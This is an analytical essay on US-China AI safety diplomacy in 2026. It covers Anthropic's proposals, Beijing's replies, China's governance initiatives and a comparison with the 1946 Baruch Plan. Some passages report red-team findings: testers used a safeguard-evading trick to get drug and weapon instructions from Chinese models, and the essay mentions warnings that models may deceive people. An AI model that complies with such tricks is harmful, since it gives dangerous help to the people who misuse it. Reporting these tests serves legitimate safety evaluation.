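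Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two futures. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its controls, stops distillation and spreads American AI around the world, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, it does not, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic estimated that the American lead in May was at least several months. The paper does not propose slowing AI development. Anthropic's main fear is that authoritarian governments will set the rules for AI, and it says an American lead would help safety talks with Chinese experts.

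In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed binding rules for American companies, including his own. Outside testers would examine powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Internationally, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards.

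In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned September's call for a slowdown into five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Amodei restated the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He ruled out a complete pause, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

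Anthropic's requests concerning China hardly changed between May and September, and it added the call for a slowdown later. This does not suggest that the warning is a pretence, because a company that wanted to disguise rivalry as safety would be unwise to publish a long paper in favour of the rivalry four months earlier. The essays fit much better with a sincere warning that comes with a self-serving remedy.

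### What Beijing answered

The foreign ministry was fairly restrained. Castillo and Chan report that its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, asked about the essay, said all parties should work together on AI. He warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of the technology, but did not say the danger was imaginary. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for a faster start on a system for managing AI's security risks.

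Accounts differ on what the commerce ministry was answering. Stan reports that it called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. Castillo and Chan instead connect the ministry's complaint to an advisory, issued a few days before the essay appeared, in which the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation. The ministry replied that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. If Stan is right, the ministry treated a businessman's essay as a statement of American policy, much as Chinese military analysts once did with DeepMind's Go program.

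The harshest reply came from the *Global Times*, a state-run tabloid. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes the tabloid's editorial, which called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to curb China's AI and exclude China from governing the technology. Yet the editorial accepted the danger and used it to argue against containment, warning that shutting China out would increase "risks of loss of control in global AI development".

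The paper also ran a news report, republished by *People's Daily*, that included comments from three specialists. Xiao Qian, vice dean of the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, said Amodei wants to protect Anthropic's commercial advantage because its closed models are losing ground to cheap Chinese open-source ones. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, saw a contradiction in asking for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the lead over it. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argued that companies gain from making AI sound dangerous, because governments then treat them as "strategic infrastructure" and investors value them more highly. Liu still thought people should take the long-term risks seriously.

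President Trump also rejected the call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Washington therefore had little interest in Amodei's proposals that would restrain American companies, but soon acted on one that restrained Chinese companies. Amodei did not choose that outcome, but it gives Beijing a practical reason for suspicion, since a government can adopt the parts of a sincere plan that suit it and ignore the rest.

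### Commercial interest, and the case against a Chinese lead

Western critics made some of the same points. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he says, but argues that every proposal would benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise any that got in its way. Karpf notes that Amodei did not delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public despite his fears. This shows that his fear has limits, but not that it is feigned, because he believes a careful company does more good at the front of the field than outside it.

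Amodei distrusts a Chinese lead mainly because of political and security risks, rather than commercial ones. In the May paper, Anthropic argued that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove this limit on their power. It cited the facial recognition and mass data collection that China's security agencies use in Xinjiang, and the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. In September, in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei added that projects tied to the Communist Party would risk losing control of AI. Even if they avoided that, he thought, they could use AI-driven drones to "militarily dominate democracies".

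Amodei extends this distrust to his own government. In June he proposed banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and closing the loophole that lets American agencies buy citizens' data in bulk. He also proposed checks on AI companies.

Anthropic also has evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. By its count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of the previous year. Concordia AI's later count of five developers in ten suggests some improvement, though the two counts may not cover the same companies. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese laboratories also often release their models' weights, which lets anyone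 remove the safeguards.

This evidence is stronger on misuse than on loss of control. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no proof that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and that American companies can hardly claim to be "carefully preventing" it. Amodei's essay supports the second objection, because the incident that alarmed him most happened at an American company.

In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questioned seven assumptions of Anthropic's May paper. Anthropic wrote that a government could put a new AI ability onto the battlefield in weeks. Ding replied that electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Anthropic also feared that China could make better use of nearly equal models, but Ding pointed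 out that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI changes the balance of power over ten years or more, chip controls have smaller benefits and larger drawbacks, such as a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers.

Ding also mocked the forecast that transformative AI was about two years away, because he had been hearing the same one since 2017. The acceleration that began that summer has made this objection much weaker. His separate point that armies and economies absorb new technology slowly still stands.

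Amodei thus fears both AI that nobody controls and AI that the Communist Party controls. China could ease the first fear by making its models safer and letting others check them, but it could not ease the second without changing how the country is governed.

### Would a wider lead make a deal more likely?

Anthropic's central claim about diplomacy is that talks with China are most likely to be useful when the United States has a large advantage. It expected a commanding lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing, including on AI governance, and to relieve companies and governments of the pressure to cut corners that a close race creates. Many Americans also favor competing and cooperating with China at the same time. Gina Raimondo, Commerce Secretary when the chip controls began, advocates this in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026).

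Whether chip controls work as leverage depends on what happens to them after the deal. Suppose that, without controls, Beijing would value continuing to race at 50 points and a deal in which both sides slow down at 45, so it would prefer to race. Suppose also that chip controls take away 20 points for as long as they last. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

| Situation | Value to Beijing of no deal | Value to Beijing of a deal | Beijing's choice |
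|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 50 | 45 | Refuse |
| Controls that a deal would lift | 30 | 45 | Accept |
| Controls that a deal would leave in place | 30 | 25 | Refuse |

In the last row, the controls leave China worse off whether or not it accepts a deal, so they don't make a deal more attractive. Amodei describes something close to this row when he talks of "holding the line on export controls" while seeking coordination. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Castillo and Chan that Beijing would ask, if Washington wants cooperation on safety while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

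Simon Goldstein and Salib start from the same difficulty in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). They argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should use the threat of throttling to push for a mutual deal. Their approach is tougher in tone than Amodei's, but it belongs in the second row, where a restriction is a way to get an agreement.

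In June, Amodei wrote that a country three years behind in AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A Chinese official who believed this could hardly sign an agreement that kept China one or two years behind, while an official who did not believe it would have less reason to fear AI.

The table, however, leaves out the danger itself. If Beijing came to think that uncontrolled AI might well kill everyone, even a deal that left China second would be better than none. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer 2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that China's refusal to slow down reflects present tensions and may change as its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. But in that case, evidence of the danger would persuade Beijing, and the size of the American lead would matter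 little.

Among other things, the controls would also have to widen the lead, and Anthropic's case that they would is reasonably good. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, though it concedes that smuggling, rented chips and distillation have kept Chinese models close.

Washington would also have to want a deal once it was far ahead. That is doubtful, because a government that expects to win has less reason to accept limits, and Trump cited the American lead when he dismissed the calls to slow down. Beijing, for its part, would have to wait three to five years while the gap grew. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

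A big lead may not make AI development safer. Ding cites a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which extra competitors make a race more dangerous in some conditions and less dangerous in others. The model deals with the number of competitors rather than the distance between them, so it is only weak evidence against Anthropic's position. Ding's more practical objection is that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, particularly if the two countries ever want to use the chips to verify an agreement.

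The claim therefore holds only under narrow conditions, and the most important is that Beijing can end the restrictions by agreeing to something. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, thinks a deal is extremely unlikely today in any case. But he argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that Washington can improve the odds of a later one.

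### Embedded evaluators and the four questions

Anthropic bound itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and by November it had begun working with evaluators. But it can also change its mind. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who complains that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

Admitting such evaluators is a real sacrifice for a company, though one that is hard to measure. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment expects them to see a company's internal models, logs, processes and communications, which few companies would show to outsiders for the sake of appearances. But a company that already works this way can offset part of the sacrifice by asking the government to require the same of its competitors. Karpf doubts that the examiners could stay independent for long, because they would sit beside people who earn several times as much, and many would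 eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Banks accept resident supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf compares voluntary examiners to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

Beijing could learn from evaluators if they publish their findings. Reports that a model is frighteningly powerful will not impress a reader who agrees with Liu that companies profit from fear. Such a reader has more reason to believe reports that a company broke its own rules or failed to monitor a training run, because these expose the company to lawsuits and embarrassment and make poor advertising. Publishing them regularly would suggest to Chinese readers that the inspections are genuine and that American laboratories have problems they did not invent.

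Beijing would learn much less about whether a company had slowed down, since it would have to trust examiners whom that company admitted and could dismiss. Anthropic could hardly admit Chinese examiners while asking for tighter security against Chinese theft. Examiners from a third country, or published methods that Chinese laboratories could apply to themselves, would help a little. Even honest examiners would tell Beijing nothing about the American government's intentions. The step places no restriction on China, so the question of easing hardly arises.

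The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could make the step more informative. According to Amodei, it advocates similar measures across the industry, so the idea now has government as well as company support. This moves towards meeting the Chinese demand that Washington first prove it binds its own companies. But advocating a measure is weaker than requiring it, and in November Amodei was still asking for legislation on embedded evaluators. A law covering every leading American developer, with penalties for refusing access, would answer much of Karpf's objection. It would also be the first part of the plan that Beijing could reasonably treat as a commitment by the United States.

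### Coordination among democracies and the four questions

The second step would bind the companies more tightly than the first, because they would accept limits on how fast they advance, but it has barely started. Leicht points out that the industry has not agreed on what counts as pacing. It might mean a ceiling on what models can do, on the computing power that companies put into research, or on the share of their resources that goes into new systems. If one large developer refused to join, the risk could remain almost as high as before, and the president could use competition law against those that did join. Support for limits extends beyond chief executives. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for the tools to pace automated AI development.

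Slowing down could cost the companies a lot, but Amodei limits what the United States would give up. He promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the country's lead. That promise makes the plan easier to defend in Washington but less convincing in Beijing, because even a government that cared only about winning could accept a slowdown guaranteed to keep it ahead.

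China could read any published standards and see when companies release new models, but it could not see the work they keep internal, including the research that most worries Amodei. It would again depend on the evaluators to check that work, so the second step is only as credible as the first.

The coalition Amodei proposed in June comes closer than anything else in his essays to offering a rival a condition it could meet. Countries that adopt its standards may join and receive chips, and ideally the whole world would. But the standards include rejecting AI-powered repression as well as controlling dangerous models. There are good moral reasons for including repression, but it means China could make its AI as safe as anyone's and still be left outside, without chips. If the coalition offered a smaller reward for meeting the safety standards alone, Beijing would learn more about what its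 members feared.

### Global coordination and the four questions

An agreement with China would bind both sides, but Amodei has described few of its terms. Shultz reports that Amodei said in a television interview that the two countries could probably agree to ban using AI to make biological weapons, but was reluctant to go much further. For now, the definite part of the third step is the chip restrictions, which apply to China.

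The chip export controls also cost Anthropic very little. Nvidia and the makers of chipmaking equipment lose sales, while Anthropic needs chips and faces weaker competition if Chinese developers have fewer of them. Its support for the controls may be sincere, but it cannot be a costly signal. A public offer to delay a finished model for a fixed time if a Chinese developer did the same would be better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic would bear the loss itself.

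Either government would find it hard to check whether the other had kept a promise to slow down. Singer describes the science of verification as young, and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. The tone of the essays makes an agreement even harder to reach. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argues that China will not negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". This is probably too strong, since governments do negotiate with countries that insult them. The adviser also cites a study which found that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public more opposed to cooperating with it against common threats. That effect could matter more, because American voters would have to support any agreement.

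The plan is weakest on the last question. Amodei said he wanted the American lead to grow over three to five years, but he didn't say how safe Chinese laboratories would have to be before he would want the restrictions loosened. He could set a standard, for example by proposing that Washington allow a set amount of additional computing power to Chinese developers that give independent evaluators the access Anthropic now gives. Amodei would probably object that safe AI in the hands of the Communist Party is still a military danger, which would be consistent with his reasoning. But Beijing would then know that better safety alone could not end the restrictions.

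## China's own AI safety diplomacy

Chinese state media treated Amodei's plan as containment presented as safety. But Beijing has been publishing its own AI safety proposals since 2023, and in them it usually asks both that everyone keep AI under human control and that countries stop restricting each other's access to technology. An American official can fairly ask whether Beijing is warning about AI in order to advance its demand for access, just as Beijing asks whether Washington's warnings serve American demands.

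### What Beijing has proposed

President Xi Jinping announced the first of these proposals on October 18, 2023, at a forum for the Belt and Road, China's programme of lending and construction abroad, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The United States had tightened its chip export controls the day before, though Beijing must have started drafting the proposal earlier.

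The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) proposed that developers make sure AI "always remains under human control", that governments test AI systems according to their risk, and that countries work together to keep the technology from terrorists. It also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It named no country, but the United States and its allies were restricting China's access to chips. The text would require very little of China. Most of it says what "we should" do, and it contains no deadline, no level of danger at which a developer must stop, and no promise about any Chinese model.

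The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which a conference in Shanghai issued in July 2025, is longer but no more binding. One of its 13 points is about safety and calls for prompt risk assessments, a system for testing AI, shared information about threats and preparation for emergencies. Another is about removing "technology barriers", and most of the rest concern data centres, energy, data and the spread of AI through the economy. The plan also includes a practical proposal for platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments, but this appears in a list of ways to help developing countries.

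At the same conference China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Iran's ambassador signed two weeks later. China's legislature ratified the treaty on November 6 in a one-sentence decision (NPC Standing Committee, 2026). Three days later the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify and that the organisation had 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). The ministry still spoke of preparing the organisation and getting it running.

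The new body is independent of the United Nations, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes. This is a change from 2023, when Beijing wanted countries to discuss such an institution within the UN, and from 2025, when it called the UN the main channel. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, a Chinese reporter asked how the organisation would relate to the UN's work on AI. Lin replied that China supports the UN and that the organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but did not explain how the two would divide the work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nonetheless called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

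Members seem to take on few obligations. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) summarizes the agreement as a list of purposes, such as steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and mentions no duty to test models, report accidents or admit inspectors. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technology and safe, ethical AI among the objectives. In November the foreign ministry said the work would focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South.

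### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi gave a speech in Shanghai the day after the signing. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance* (Xi, 2026), he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control over AI specifically. Her comment appears in *Forum*, a collection published after the speech by DigiChina, a Stanford University project.

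Arcesati is cautious about interpreting the phrase, because Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable" and may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published a day before the speech, used human control broadly to include preserving people's judgment and power. Western researchers take "loss of control" to mean a superintelligence that nobody can switch off. Xi may have meant that too, but this is unclear from the speech.

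Directly after the passage on human control, Xi said that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. AP's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026) presented this as a rebuke to the United States for its technology restrictions. The complaint has some force, because American export rules have used the word "security" to mean many things. It also applies to China, since Xi's own 2014 doctrine of national security covers about twenty fields, including AI. Arcesati also mentions press reports that Beijing may limit foreign access to Chinese open-source models, and says it is unclear whether the aim is to contain dangerous AI or to keep Chinese know-how from leaking. If Beijing limits access to protect know-how, it will be doing what Xi objected to.

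The speech does contain specific promises. Over five years, China will give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, set up AI application centres with six international groupings, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. These are all forms of aid, and none limits what a Chinese developer may build.

### Who in China is worried

China's scientists and policy advisers provide better evidence of sincere concern than its diplomatic texts do. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, to the worries of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Invitations to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and Chinese signatures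 on an international statement about extinction, helped make the subject respectable in China. The group then designed a body that could speak to foreigners about catastrophic risk without upsetting anyone important in Beijing, and launched it in February 2025 alongside a summit in Paris.

Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet; and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In June 2025 Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Some Chinese scientists were giving such warnings years before the government had a diplomatic use for them, so their concern is hard to explain as diplomacy.

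Singer and colleagues think that the government supported the association mostly because it wanted China to take part in global discussions. The association represents China abroad and advises the government, but unlike the American and British institutes, it does not test models itself. Several members do so separately, including Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Washington put on its Entity List a month after the association's launch. Another member, a centre under the industry ministry, has little background in AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to balance the safety advocates by speaking for development. The association's English name puts safety before development, which is more reassuring to foreigners. Its Chinese name puts development first, but that is the usual order in Chinese official language, so it is weak evidence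 of the association's priorities.

Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments. Zhipu AI signed the international set that companies made in Seoul in May 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set in December 2024, which included testing their models for weaknesses and having staff responsible for safety. Only five of the ten developers in Concordia AI's count had reported safety results, which shows how loosely companies have treated such commitments.

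Research looks healthier. Concordia AI counted about 60% more Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier models in April 2026 than in June 2025. But the field has been growing everywhere, and researchers can publish a great deal that no company applies. Still, these researchers are choosing to spend their careers on the problem, and some will end up advising ministries.

The government has written some of this into law. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025) describes an article, in effect from January 1, 2026, that promotes both AI research and the management of AI's risks. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Such rules would be more credible than the speech, because Chinese companies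 would have to obey them whether or not foreigners were watching.

### What else the safety language is good for

The case against Beijing's sincerity rests partly on documents that Chinese officials wrote for Chinese readers. The China Media Project, which studies China's press and official language, notes that the government's 2017 AI plan named a stronger international position as the technology's main benefit, ahead of security and economic growth. In 2025 China's internet regulator published an AI risk framework that used many terms from the international safety community. According to an expert commentary released with it, the framework would help "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so make it easier for Chinese AI to expand abroad.

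That is about as plain an admission of instrumental use as either country has made. The framework may still be more than a sham, because a company that wants foreign customers to trust its models has a reason to make them safe, at least in the ways those customers can check. But few customers will check whether a model could help someone else make a weapon, and Chinese models have done badly on this. The China Media Project's testers used an old, simple trick to get instructions for making drugs and weapons from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI had blocked the trick long before, and it closed the testers' accounts when they tried it. The test covered only a few models, all now out of date, but its result agrees with the much larger gap that US government testers found between DeepSeek and American models.

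Releasing models openly makes the problem harder to fix, because a company cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. The China Media Project argues that real solutions would probably make Chinese models less accessible, and that Beijing will not accept this because open-source AI is a national strategy. Schaefer says the strategy is attractive because cheap open models give China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. Lutnick similarly hoped to make Chinese developers dependent on American chips.

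China's appeal to developing countries fits both explanations. Schaefer calls the new organisation a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and a way to move poorer countries onto Chinese technology. But Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, notes that most countries have no frontier laboratory and reasonably fear exclusion from the AI economy. A government in Africa may want the training places and not care much why Beijing offers them. It gains access to AI by joining, which has little to do with whether anyone can control the most powerful models.

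### Two readings of the same record

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, gives the most sympathetic reading of China's AI safety diplomacy. MIRI wants governments to agree not to build superintelligence, so it has reason to hope that China is willing. The memo collects several years of statements by Chinese leaders and experts. In 2023, for example, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", and in January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in Davos against "reckless competition among countries".

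The memo shows that Chinese officials have talked about the danger repeatedly and at a high level, but it shows less about what they want. MIRI quotes Xi's passage on human control without the next sentence, about overstretching national security, and quotes the 2023 initiative without its objections to exclusive groups and coercive measures. An American reader would conclude that Beijing had asked only for safety, while a reader of AP's headline would learn mainly that Xi had chided the United States. Xi's speech contained both the appeal for safety and the criticism, and he presumably meant both.

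Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, take a position between the two sides. They believe that the experts are worried about catastrophe but doubt that the leadership is as worried. The China Media Project accepts that some Chinese scientists may be sincere, but thinks they cannot make the government do what it does not want to do, and expects "China first, not safety first". So the three disagree less about whether the experts are sincere than about how much influence they have.

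Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says Chinese officials thought the safety of the models themselves was a distant problem while those models lagged, and that Beijing talks about it more now that they are close to the frontier. This explanation makes the dispute harder to settle, because a government with newly advanced models has more reason both to fear the technology and to appear responsible while selling it. Either motive would explain why China's tone changed when it did.

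What leaders say at home can help show whether they are sincere, since they have less to gain there from impressing foreigners. According to Arcesati, Xi had already warned about future technologies in general at a January 2026 meeting of the Politburo, the party's top leadership. Lu notes that Xi gave more attention to AI safety at a national science conference a few days before the Shanghai speech. This is modest evidence of sincerity, though the party knows foreigners study its published accounts of such meetings.

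In June 2025, Singer and colleagues wrote that the next month's conference in Shanghai would show how seriously top leaders took frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. By that standard, the result is mixed. The 2025 plan included a paragraph on safety, and Xi's statements went further a year later, but the definite commitments were about training and weather.

Beijing's concern for AI safety would be easier to judge if safety conflicted with something else it wanted. Suppose a Chinese company is about to publish the weights of a model that gives real help with biological weapons. If regulators stopped the release until the model passed a test for that danger, they would give up some of the influence that open models bring, which a government interested only in influence would be reluctant to do. Keeping the weights from everybody would suggest that regulators feared the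 model, whereas keeping them from foreigners but letting any Chinese company have them would suggest that regulators were protecting know-how.

Another useful test is what China does when the United States offers nothing in return. If China tightened its rules on catastrophic risks while the chip controls stayed in place, it would probably be doing so for its own reasons. If progress at home stopped whenever chip talks went badly, the sceptics would have a good case.

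### The four questions put to Beijing

China's international proposals hardly bind it, but its domestic rules do bind Chinese companies. Beijing deserves credit for that, since Washington has preferred voluntary arrangements. But Beijing already makes companies register their models, mostly to police political content, so it could also make them all publish their safety test results, as some already do. It has not, and that is a better reason for doubt than anything in Xi's speech. The United States has no such federal requirement either, so American officials are not well placed to criticize China for lacking one.

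The proposals have also required little sacrifice from China. The foreign ministry said that being the first to ratify the agreement showed China's "sincere willingness", but a country gives up little by ratifying a treaty that it proposed and whose headquarters it will host. The training places and weather systems cost money, but they also earn goodwill, so a government that did not fear AI at all would fund them just as readily. Limiting open models would be a real sacrifice, but so far Xi has recommitted China to openness.

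China does better at letting outsiders check its models, partly by accident. Anyone can download an open Chinese model and test its safeguards more fully than those of an American company's closed model. This is how outsiders have found the weaknesses in Chinese models. But they cannot see how a Chinese laboratory trains its next model, or what officials do when a registered model turns out to be dangerous. The association at Tsinghua could answer some of these questions for foreigners if the government gave it the authority to inspect laboratories and publish its findings.

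Beijing has asked Washington to lift its restrictions but has not said in these texts what safety measures China would take in return. Its concessions have followed the same pattern as the American ones. For example, it postponed limits on rare earths in exchange for a pause in American listings. The new organisation is open to any country, and the foreign ministry says it would welcome more members. It is therefore more inclusive than Amodei's coalition of democracies, which China could not join without changing its politics. But nobody has announced a safety standard for joining, so membership gives governments no reason to make careless developers more careful. The 2025 plan's platforms for recognising safety assessments could provide that reason if Beijing offered them to Washington and let countries whose tests met a common standard sell their models to members more easily.

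## The Baruch Plan for atomic energy, 1946

Washington and Beijing would each like the other to make the first sacrifice. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same quarrel in 1946 over the atomic bomb, which only the United States had at the time. The Americans offered to give up their bombs once international controls were working, but the Soviet government wanted them to destroy the bombs first.

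Scientists pressed for international control of atomic energy before Hiroshima. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that in 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating, but neither took his advice. In September 1945 the American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, warned in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that an Anglo-American monopoly would drive Moscow into a "secret armament race of a rather desperate character". Stimson guessed that the Soviet Union would need between four and twenty years to learn how to make a bomb, and it took four. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways to control atomic energy.

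### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The State Department needed a proposal for the commission, and a committee led by Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, assigned it to a board of consultants. David Lilienthal, a former head of the government's Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the board, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most of the drafting. The board finished in March.

According to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants thought a simple ban on atomic weapons would be unrealistic and that adding inspectors would not make it safe. A country could use much the same materials and plants for power stations as for bombs, so inspectors would have had to guess at its intentions. The consultants instead proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the UN own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could do safer work, such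 as medical research, under licence. Inspectors who found a national government running a dangerous plant would then know it had broken the rules, whatever the plant was for.

The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. The consultants also hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in material that would make it useless for bombs. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that this was impractical.

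The consultants left most of the timetable to negotiation but insisted that the Authority start by finding and controlling raw materials. They assured American readers that if the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position". This was sensible reassurance for a public afraid of losing the bomb, but the American delegation later offered copies of the report to every member of the UN commission, including the Soviet Union.

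### Baruch's changes

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of their plan. His speech of June 14, 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), began by telling the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". The United States was warning about the survival of civilisation while it was still the only country with atomic bombs.

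Baruch kept the Authority, though he left more of the mining to private companies. The consultants had relied on openness and early warning. Baruch's biggest change was to call for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, which the great powers could not veto in the Security Council. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, leaving little time for debate.

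Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, all thought the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. Doyle (1946), in *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*, advised Acheson in June against raising enforcement yet. For Moscow, though, the veto was protection against a Council full of American allies. Baruch had therefore provoked a dispute by insisting on ending the veto, which would have done little for American security. He could not easily back down because he had told the American public that it was essential.

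Baruch also said that the United States would stop making atomic bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full know-how only when an adequate system of control was operating effectively. He said a country giving up a winning weapon needed "more than words to reassure it".

### Gromyko's answer, and who gives up what first

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that reversed the order. Under the draft, which the Marxists Internet Archive reproduces, countries would promise never to use or make atomic weapons and destroy their stockpiles within three months of the treaty's taking effect. Within six months they would pass laws to punish violators. The draft provided for no inspectors, so each government would be trusted to police itself.

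The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered by listing weapons bans that had failed, according to *Soviet’s Proposal*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. Thirty countries had signed a protocol in 1925 against using gas or bacteria in war, but the major powers had kept researching both.

The table shows what each government would have held and known at each point if both had kept their promises.

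| Point in the process | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| American order: treaty talks | Keeps all its bombs, plants and practical know-how | Keeps its secret bomb programme; learns some American theory |
| American order: uranium survey | Keeps its bombs and plants; learns where Soviet uranium is | Loses the secrecy of its uranium; learns what Americans know about raw materials |
| American order: Authority takes over plants, on a timetable still to negotiate | Keeps its bombs until controls work | Can no longer build a bomb of its own |
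| American order: controls fully working | Gives up its bombs and shares its know-how | Has no bombs; shares the same knowledge |
| Soviet order: three months after the treaty takes effect | Has no bombs, but still has plants and know-how; cannot see the Soviet programme | Has promised to stop its programme, but nobody checks |
| Soviet order: inspection, if a later treaty provides it | Learns what Soviet plants are doing | Learns what American plants are doing |

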